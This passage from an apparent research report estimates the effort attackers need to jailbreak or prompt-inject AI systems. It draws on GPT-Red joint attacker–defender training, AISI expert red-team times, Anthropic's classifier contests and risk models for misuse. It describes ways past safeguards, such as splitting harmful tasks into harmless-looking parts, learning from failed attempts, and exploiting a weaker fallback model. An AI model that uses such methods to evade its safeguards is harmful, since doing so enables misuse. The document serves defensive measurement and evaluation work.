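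In each of these rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. The table gives the results at 4,096 visits. Each attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attackers it started from.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's compute | Attacker's win rate |
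|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no adversarial training | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| After nine rounds | 7,337 | 26% | 59% |

Adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat, but more of it did not steadily improve its robustness. The May 2024 version received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 version, yet it lost more often, to an attacker with only 9% more training.

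The nine-round version of KataGo had learned to beat all the earlier attackers in its series. With moderate search, defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker they were training on, but the next attacker usually found a variation that worked. To people, these variations looked almost the same and were equally easy to stop, but KataGo did not generalize from one to another.

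Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that was not used in the nine rounds. After training with 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits. The defense was more robust when KataGo searched more. At lower amounts of search, the attacker needed slightly more than four times as much training compute each time the search quadrupled, mainly because each practice game took more compute. At 4,096 visits, the attacker's win rate leveled off at 4%.

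The percentages understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defense, because most of KataGo's compute went into learning to play Go, which a developer would have needed anyway. The original program took 21,681 GPU-days and the nine-round version 28,296, so the defense took about 6,600. The new attacker took about a fifth as much compute as the defense, and the last attacker in the series took slightly more than the defense. The totals for the defense and the last attacker both include training the eight attackers in between.

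Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Finding attacks also took most of the compute in Howe and colleagues' experiments with classifiers. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but collecting them would require a way to find attacks with less compute.

### Training an attacker and its targets together

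OpenAI has since applied a similar method to language models on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026.

In a typical training scenario, a defender model carries out an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red can change one part of what the defender will read, such as a single search result or a few unimportant files. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it can see how the defender responds to a limited number of drafts. It can often also see the probability the defender assigned to each token, which most outside attackers can't.

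Training repeats these steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attack, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red tries out drafts and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for those.
4. The defender reads the attack and continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.
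6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could earn its reward by refusing to do anything. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how harmful the answer is, and the attacker tries to raise the score while the defender tries to lower it.

The choice of defenders affects what the attacker learns. When trained against only one defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many models with different weaknesses, so it had to probe each one. In an earlier run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

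OpenAI also tried training only the attacker. That attacker did better against the defender it had trained on but worse against others. An outsider who wants to break one particular system doesn't need an attacker as versatile as GPT-Red, and may be able to train a narrower one with less compute.

During joint training, the attack success rate fell when the defender learned to resist one approach and rose again when the attacker found another. When Wallace and colleagues paired saved attackers and defenders from different stages, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against both old and new defenders, so the two sides were not just repeating a cycle.

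The whole run used about as much compute as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind, but they give no figure in FLOPs or dollars, so readers can't calculate an offense–defense slope from their results.

### Learning from failed attempts

GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing why it failed, but the simplest formula for repeated attempts assumes that each one has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this ability to revise helps, using an internal OpenAI model without special training for the task instead of GPT-Red. They compared independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts in which the model could see the earlier results.

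Both kinds of attack succeeded more often with more queries, but the sequential attacks succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and their lead was largest when that number was high. Learning from failures can quickly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. For example, if every attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has a 33% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

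This is evidence for one of the two effects Littlewood and colleagues expected, that attackers who learn from failure should have a rising hazard rate. If so, tests that use only independent attempts will overstate the number of queries a capable attacker needs. But a sequential attacker uses more compute for the same number of queries, because it also has to process a growing record of what it has tried.

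Another experiment compared attackers by the number of tokens they used. GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both used the same tools and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

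GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, so a token presumably takes about the same compute for both. GPT-Red achieved more with that compute on the hard scenarios because of its training. If a developer had tested the agent only with GPT-5.5, the remaining scenarios would have looked nearly unbreakable because the curve was flattening. The experiment had only ten scenarios and three runs per attacker, which is too small to show how many times more efficient GPT-Red is.

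### How GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI's project summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Access to the target explains some of this advantage. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers when it could not test its attacks, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

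OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and tested it in several ways. The easiest test replayed the human attacks from the competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. Fixed attacks are the easiest kind to defend against, so this result is like KataGo beating an attacker it could already handle.

The hardest tests used attacks and situations that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held back one set of tasks from each general area, and all the tasks in one area, coding with an agent. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. OpenAI had picked these attacks for their strength, so an average attack would succeed less often.

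OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack each recent model directly in the competition scenarios and let it test and revise its attacks. The success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its generation. This rate is an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke. If every attempt had a 4% chance of success, an attacker would need 25 attempts on average and would have a 64% chance of succeeding within 25. The test left out the other safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so attacks on the full system should take more effort.

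GPT-5.6 Sol did much better against direct injections, in which the user types the attack into the chat to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red succeeded in 0.05% of these attempts.

The gains were mostly in the kind of attack that GPT-Red had practiced. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol performed about the same as GPT-5.5 in a test of jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. OpenAI was still revising that test and treats its results as a rough indication.

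### What a fresh attacker would need

These results show that GPT-5.6 became much harder for GPT-Red to break, but not how much effort it would take to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses during the test, but it had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5.

The Go experiments are a reason to distinguish robustness against a known attacker from robustness against new ones. Defenders in those experiments also won more than 95% of games against the attacker they had trained on, but further training then produced attackers that won most games. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only the old attackers, the nine-round version of KataGo would have looked nearly secure. The equivalent next step for GPT-5.6 would be to train new attackers against it with different amounts of compute, up to the amount used for GPT-Red, and record how many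 queries each one needs per success. Wallace and colleagues do not report how this number changes with the attacker's training compute.

But an outsider would have more trouble training that attacker than the Go researchers did, because they could run KataGo's network as often as they liked. GPT-5.6 runs on OpenAI's servers, so an outsider would have to get a very large number of suspicious queries past the provider, or train on open models and hope that the attacks transfer. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained for one target often do poorly against newer ones. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private and can use it on each new model. None of this helps the developer of a model with published weights, because attackers can run that model as often as they like.

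Some outside evidence on GPT-5.6 already exists, but it concerns jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of the model and its safeguards. The best jailbreak initially let the model solve 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have blocked, but none after OpenAI added further protections. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of its tests, often within hours.

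Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the exact safety policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Their hours are therefore not an estimate of how long an outsider would need. But with this information, skilled people quickly found weaknesses that a huge automated search had missed. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

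OpenAI keeps updating its attackers along with its models. It reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it used its latest internal attackers to check the model's improved resistance to jailbreaks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, another model of that generation: 99.99% resistance to direct injections and 97.13% to those hidden in outside material. If the second figure is an average over attempts, attackers would need about 35 attempts per success. That would be a small gain over GPT-5.6's result if the attacker was still GPT-Red, and a much larger one if OpenAI had trained a stronger attacker since then.

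## How long do experts need to break deployed AI systems?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose red team found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, is a government body that has tested AI systems since November 2023. It works with the main AI companies and often records how long its experts need to break a system. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes the first two years of testing.

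The experts pose as malicious users and look for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies explains that a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so getting past the safeguards once is not enough. AISI also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. It had found a jailbreak that met this standard for every system it had tested.

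### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's best-known figures compare two unnamed models that came out six months apart. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological-misuse requests, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. The expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the later model required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

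The seven hours include inventing a new attack, while the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding the public one. Anyone who obtained the new jailbreak before the company fixed it might also have needed only minutes. The later model presumably resisted the attacks that were public at the time, which is a real improvement, but the 40-fold difference partly reflects what attackers had already published.

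Each figure also comes from a single success. If the chance of a breakthrough stayed constant over time, the 95% interval for the ratio of the average times would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. The later model was probably harder to break, but the tests can't show how much harder.

AISI's testers are specialists, and companies sometimes give them information that outsiders lack, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that these two tests measured how often the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

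### What the hours depend on

Davies gives further times from the same team and calls time "a pretty rough metric".

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Provider, recent models (biology) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | about 10 |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biology) | about 30 |

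The last row helps explain why some public claims about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A developer can correctly report that its model resists biology jailbreaks for hours, even though people post its harmful answers on other subjects online soon after release.

That row is also the best evidence about what makes a system hard to break. Both tests used the same model, so its general capability can't explain the 30-fold difference. AISI attributes the difference to companies putting more money and work into defending some subjects than others, for example by adding monitoring models that detect only biological misuse. The subject may also account for part of the difference, because a developer can block a topic more strictly if few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it.

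AISI also compared robustness with capability across models. It took attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and plotted their average success rate against each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the relationship was weak, and GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

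This supports only half of AISI's explanation, since the chart doesn't measure what companies spent. It also uses success rates, not hours. But the hours experts needed did rise after companies added new safeguards. AISI mentions Anthropic's classifiers, the companies' faster repair of jailbreaks that testers report, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Greater capability can help the attacker if the safeguards don't keep up, because a capable model may understand a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model misses.

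None of this helps much once a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can remove the refusals with a little training and turn off any monitoring. AISI's experts broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the time they needed for poorly defended closed models.

Davies doesn't expect the longer times to last without further work. Every time defenders made progress, the team found more sophisticated attacks, and Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping a dedicated adversary.

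### Anthropic's classifiers

AISI had not published a second edition of its report by late November 2026, so most of the newer figures come from developers. Anthropic has published the most, starting with figures for its constitutional classifiers. These separate models check the user's requests and the main model's responses, and block forbidden exchanges. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

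*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get a protected Claude model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype protecting the model blocked too many harmless requests and used too much computation for everyday service. A revised version raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

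In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 people who took part spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. That is about 900 hours of combined effort for each person who finished.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced the computation with a two-stage design. A check that uses little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system added about 1% to the computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated search had produced universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

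### Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic adapted the two-stage design to block help with cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. A probe examines the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a second model, which decides whether to block them. When an exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's products.

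Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05% because it counts whole sessions, covers more subjects and includes exchanges that Anthropic meant to block.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 states the company's goal in terms of attacker effort. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. To test this, it wrote a set of realistic cyberattack tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

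Gray Swan ran a public contest with these tasks. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. These totals imply an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, so few attempts can have involved much new work. Participants found no universal jailbreak. They found two jailbreaks that worked on one task each, and both tasks were among the simpler ones.

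Participants in the public contest also attacked Opus 4.8, with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, rather than Fable 5 itself. Only a smaller private contest used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Neither contest let participants automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. An attacker who could do either would make more progress per hour.

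AISI's experts made faster progress, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that produced single answers to questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get the model through a long task in the time they had. The measured effort therefore depends on what counts as a break, and the time needed for a complete attack is unknown. AISI warned that these were interim results, that the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and that the times should not be compared with those from its tests of other systems.

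Other testers reported similar difficulties:

- Trajectory Labs found a way to complete one of the harder tasks on an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the final version. Another five days of automated search produced no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a single task and failed.
- An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on requests for a single harmful answer, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

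The partner's result suggests that an expert could no longer break such a system in 10 minutes by looking up an attack, the way AISI did with the earlier of the two models it tested. The result provides little evidence about how long a new attack would take.

Anthropic's own automated attacker allows a fairer comparison between models, because it attempted the same kind of tasks against each, with the same limit of 400 turns. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Unlike the contest participants, it could go back after a block and try something else.

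### After the release

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique also prompted the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 became unavailable for a time but was back by July 1, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

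A persistent attacker might still get through, unless the misses are confined to a few unusual versions of the technique or Anthropic notices the repeated attempts.

The episode also shows that how serious a jailbreak is depends on more than the hours it took to find. Anthropic now rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find or obtain them. In September, it said it still had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one severe on all four counts, which implies that the technique behind the export controls was not critical by Anthropic's scale.

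### Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, describes a longer test by Trajectory Labs. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and could not complete any of the attack tasks with Fable 5.1 alone.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that looked harmless on their own. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided, so it doesn't regard these sessions as serious failures of the safeguards.

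The result depends heavily on that judgment. If the four sessions count as successes, the testers needed about 18 hours for each one; otherwise, they had no successes in 74 hours. Anthropic's reading is plausible, since the second model supplied the decisive steps, but the company was judging its own product. Timing the second model on the same tasks without Fable 5.1 would show how much Fable 5.1 had contributed.

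Any safeguard that judges each conversation separately can miss harmful requests that have been split into parts that look harmless on their own. OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker's chance of success could then fall as they continue, because their earlier attempts lead the model to refuse more requests. A test that uses a new account for every attempt would miss this effect and underestimate the effort needed.

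A refusal rate can't be converted into the hours an expert would need to write a working jailbreak, because it averages over jailbreaks of very different quality. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests would mean about 12 attempts per success if every attempt had the same chance, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes similar safeguards for the model the company released in November. Flagged cybersecurity questions usually go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. The new model costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, which would distort any comparison of the two in dollars.

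### Success after many prompt injections

For prompt injection, developers usually measure attacker effort in attempts. The Fable 5.1 system card includes a Gray Swan test with 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models and reported the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
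|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

If every attempt on Fable 5 had the same 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 8.6% after 15 attempts. The measured rate rose more slowly, to 6.5%, as one would expect when some scenarios are harder than others. Fable 5.1's results show no such slowdown, but they include only five successes in 7,124 attempts, too few to determine the shape of the curve. That is about 1,400 attempts per success, with a 95% interval of roughly 600 to 4,400.

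These were fixed attacks, however. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that learns from its results, and trained a stronger version of it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. With up to 200 attempts per scenario, this version succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios and on 57% of all attempts, or fewer than two attempts per success against the same product. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker rarely gets to practice on the exact situation they will face.

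All the successful attacks came from conversations in which the cyber safeguards had misclassified the coding agent's work as a possible cyberattack and switched to Opus 4.8, an older model that was easier to hijack. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A defense against misuse had therefore made prompt injection easier. Adding Anthropic's probes for injected instructions reduced the success rate to 12.8%, or about eight attempts per success.

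### Which figures can be compared

AISI's biology times are the most comparable of the expert times, because one team attacked the same kind of request and aimed for a similar result. But each is a single, rounded measurement, so only large differences among them are meaningful. Results from one automated attacker on one set of tasks, such as the 57% for Opus 4.8 and the 5% for Fable 5, are also comparable with each other.

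Similar times to a jailbreak don't show that two systems are equally hard to break, because the times can measure different things. AISI found jailbreaks within hours for both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, for example. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were universal, and OpenAI had given the testers inside information, while the early Fable 5 jailbreak produced only single answers.

Hours from a public contest are not equivalent to expert hours. A thousand people who each spend an hour trying familiar ideas may achieve less than one expert who works for a week and learns from every failure. We therefore can't conclude from Anthropic's 1,000 contest hours and AISI's seven expert hours that Fable 5 is more than 140 times as hard to break as the later model in AISI's comparison.

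Tests that found no universal jailbreak differ in how much they can rule out. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the rule that Timm and colleagues used for prices gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find one, equal to about a third of the hours spent searching.

| Test without a universal jailbreak | Hours spent | Lower limit on the average time |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, prototype | 3,000 | 1,000 hours |
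| Constitutional classifiers, two-stage version | 1,700 | 570 hours |
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards, public contest on Opus 4.8 | 1,000 | 330 hours |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | 74 | 25 hours |

Each limit applies only to the kind of people who took part and the methods they could use. The limit is lower for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 because Trajectory Labs spent less time on it, so the difference isn't evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker. The 25 hours spent on Fable 5.1 may even have been the harder test, because professional testers worked on the actual model, while most contest participants attacked an older one.

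## What does a measured effort say about real-world risk?

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the minimum effort needed to break a model. If an expert breaks it in seven hours, someone else may still know a method that takes ten minutes. A developer who wants to call a system safe needs a lower limit, and a failed attack gives one only for the method that failed.

Let e(m) be the effort that method m takes. The least effort is

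E* = the smallest e(m) over all possible methods,

including those nobody has thought of. Leaving luck aside, a success after effort e shows that E* ≤ e. A failure with method m shows only that e(m) > e, and E* could still be close to zero.

### Twelve defenses and better attacks

The best available attack method can be much more effective than the ones a developer tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defenses, most of which had looked secure in their designers' tests. They used gradient search, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defense, they picked whatever seemed most likely to work.

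Two of the defenses add instructions meant to keep a model focused on its user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the figures were 2% and 96%. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time. Against one defense, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time when given that information.

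Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on every challenge. A developer who had tested only with the search would have judged the model secure on the challenges where the search failed. The participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded, which most outside attackers can't do.

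Against one defense, the trained attacker scored poorly at first, found a few attempts that partly worked, and then improved very quickly. A tester who stopped before the rapid improvement and extrapolated from the flat curve would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to break the defense.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defense worked at all, not the least effort needed to break it. They argue that a defense that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors is not hard to break in the way that encryption is. Ehghaghi and colleagues would still count such a defense as useful if a day on a cluster costs more than the attack is worth. Both positions are reasonable, but the second requires knowing who the attackers are and what they stand to gain.

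### From effort to harm

Littlewood and colleagues left open how much effort attackers will actually spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers that question alongside red-team results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper makes one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

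The developer's estimate has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents what a harmful project would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer plots how many each person gets through against the time spent evading safeguards, and gives full credit only for answers as helpful as an unprotected model's.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would keep interrupting the search, so red-teamers keep their accounts and take a time penalty whenever they would have lost one. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks on new accounts.
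4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the project each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does.

Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage per success, f(t) the probability density of the time an attacker is willing to invest, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The expected harm per year is

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

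Safeguards enter as a delay. If an attacker makes Q requests per week with an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) weeks, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then. The assistant's contribution to risk is R with the assistant minus R without it.

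Here is an example in which every number is an assumption:

- Each year 100 people start a harmful project. All of them work for at least two weeks, and after that half of those remaining give up every four weeks.
- The project takes 26 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with an unprotected assistant.
- Evading the safeguards adds four weeks, and account bans add another four.
- One in ten of those who finish causes harm, and each success does $10 million of damage.

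| Situation | Weeks needed | Attackers who finish | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 26 | 1.6 | $1.6 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 25 | $25 million |
| Safeguards without bans | 14 | 12.5 | $12.5 million |
| Safeguards and bans | 18 | 6.3 | $6.3 million |

The unprotected assistant adds $23.4 million a year to the expected harm, and the protected one adds $4.7 million, or 80% less. If evasion and bans together took attackers 16 weeks, the assistant would save them no time and add no expected harm. So whether eight weeks of effort is a lot depends on how much time the assistant would save attackers without protection.

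The harm also depends on how persistent the attackers are. Suppose half of those still trying give up every 20 weeks instead of every four. The protected assistant then adds about $14 million in harm a year, three times as much as before, although the safeguards are just as hard to evade. The harm doubles if twice as many people try.

Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that any errors overstate the risk. Their red-teamers are more skilled than novices, may start with the easiest requests, and earn bonuses for success. The red-teamers hold no shares in the developer, since profiting from the product's release would give them a reason not to try too hard. But the estimates of how many attackers there are and how persistent they are come from expert judgment, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also leave out attackers with more skill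 or money.

### One jailbreak, many users

In the model, each attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards. If someone shares a universal jailbreak, the delay almost disappears for everyone who gets it. Seven hours of expert work divided among 1,000 users is about 25 seconds each. In the example, expected harm would climb back toward $25 million a year.

Criminals already sell AI tools that evade safeguards, so their customers can pay for a subscription instead of doing that work themselves. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool offered on BreachForums in 2025 that was essentially Grok with instructions to ignore its safety rules. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot for criminals with five subscription tiers. Researchers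 at the security company ThreatDown found that it had no model of its own and rented commercial AI. According to the security company Rapid7, most such services resell jailbreaks, access to commercial models or modified open-weight models.

An advertisement for a jailbreak doesn't prove that the jailbreak works. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports offers of jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and discussion of alleged ones for Fable 5, but sellers in these markets often lie. Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes a growing number of fraudulent offers that name capabilities without demonstrating them.

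Attackers can also choose which model to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says in its subtitle that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Some attackers don't need to break anything, because they can use open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even perfect safeguards on a closed model would therefore keep its abilities on those tasks from attackers for only about that long. A high effort figure for one system shows that the system is hard to misuse, but attackers may be able to get the same help elsewhere with much less effort.

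### Larger budgets and cheaper expertise

If a defense multiplies the computation an attack takes by G, it loses its advantage once the computation available to attackers has doubled log₂ G times. A 40-fold increase is offset after about 5.3 doublings. That takes a little over five years if available computation doubles every year, and about eight years if it doubles every 18 months, the rate that Blaze and colleagues assumed for computing power at a given price.

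AISI measured a 40-fold rise in expert hours. Faster chips don't make an expert's hour cheaper, but AI agents might. If an expert charges $200 an hour and an agent can do the same work for $5, using the agent would offset the cost of a 40-fold increase in hours, even without faster chips. Many copies of the agent could also work at once.

Agents can already do some expert attack work. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, got through AISI's hardest cyber range, a practice environment for attacks on computer networks. Attacking a network is a different skill from jailbreaking a model, so the result doesn't show what an automated jailbreak costs. But GPT-Red had already broken far more prompt injection scenarios than human red-teamers did, though it had better access to the target. A figure in expert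 hours should therefore include a date and, where possible, the cost of getting an AI to do the same job.

### Detection, bans and repairs

Red teams usually measure effort against a fixed system, but a real developer can respond to attacks. In the safety case, classifiers record suspicious requests, and the developer suspends and then bans users who keep sending them. It also retrains its models every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found.

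Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a harmful project takes time even with full access to the assistant. A developer who repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would therefore act before risk crossed the threshold. The one-month figure is arbitrary and the three-month figure depends on the invented settings, but it is plausible that a quick response would interrupt harmful projects. In the example above, a person who starts a ten-week project with a shared jailbreak loses the jailbreak by week four if the developer responds within a month. People who were nearly finished when the jailbreak appeared could still benefit.

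Quick repairs also reduce what a jailbreak is worth. Suppose finding one costs $10,000 and it earns $500 a day. The attacker needs 20 days to break even and would lose $6,500 if the repair came after a week. Claremont Graduate University reports that jailbreaks sold underground stop working within days to weeks.

Repairing Fable 5 took a little over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique behind the export controls came from researchers at Amazon, who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The new classifier that blocks the technique also flags more harmless coding requests, so the repair inconveniences ordinary users too.

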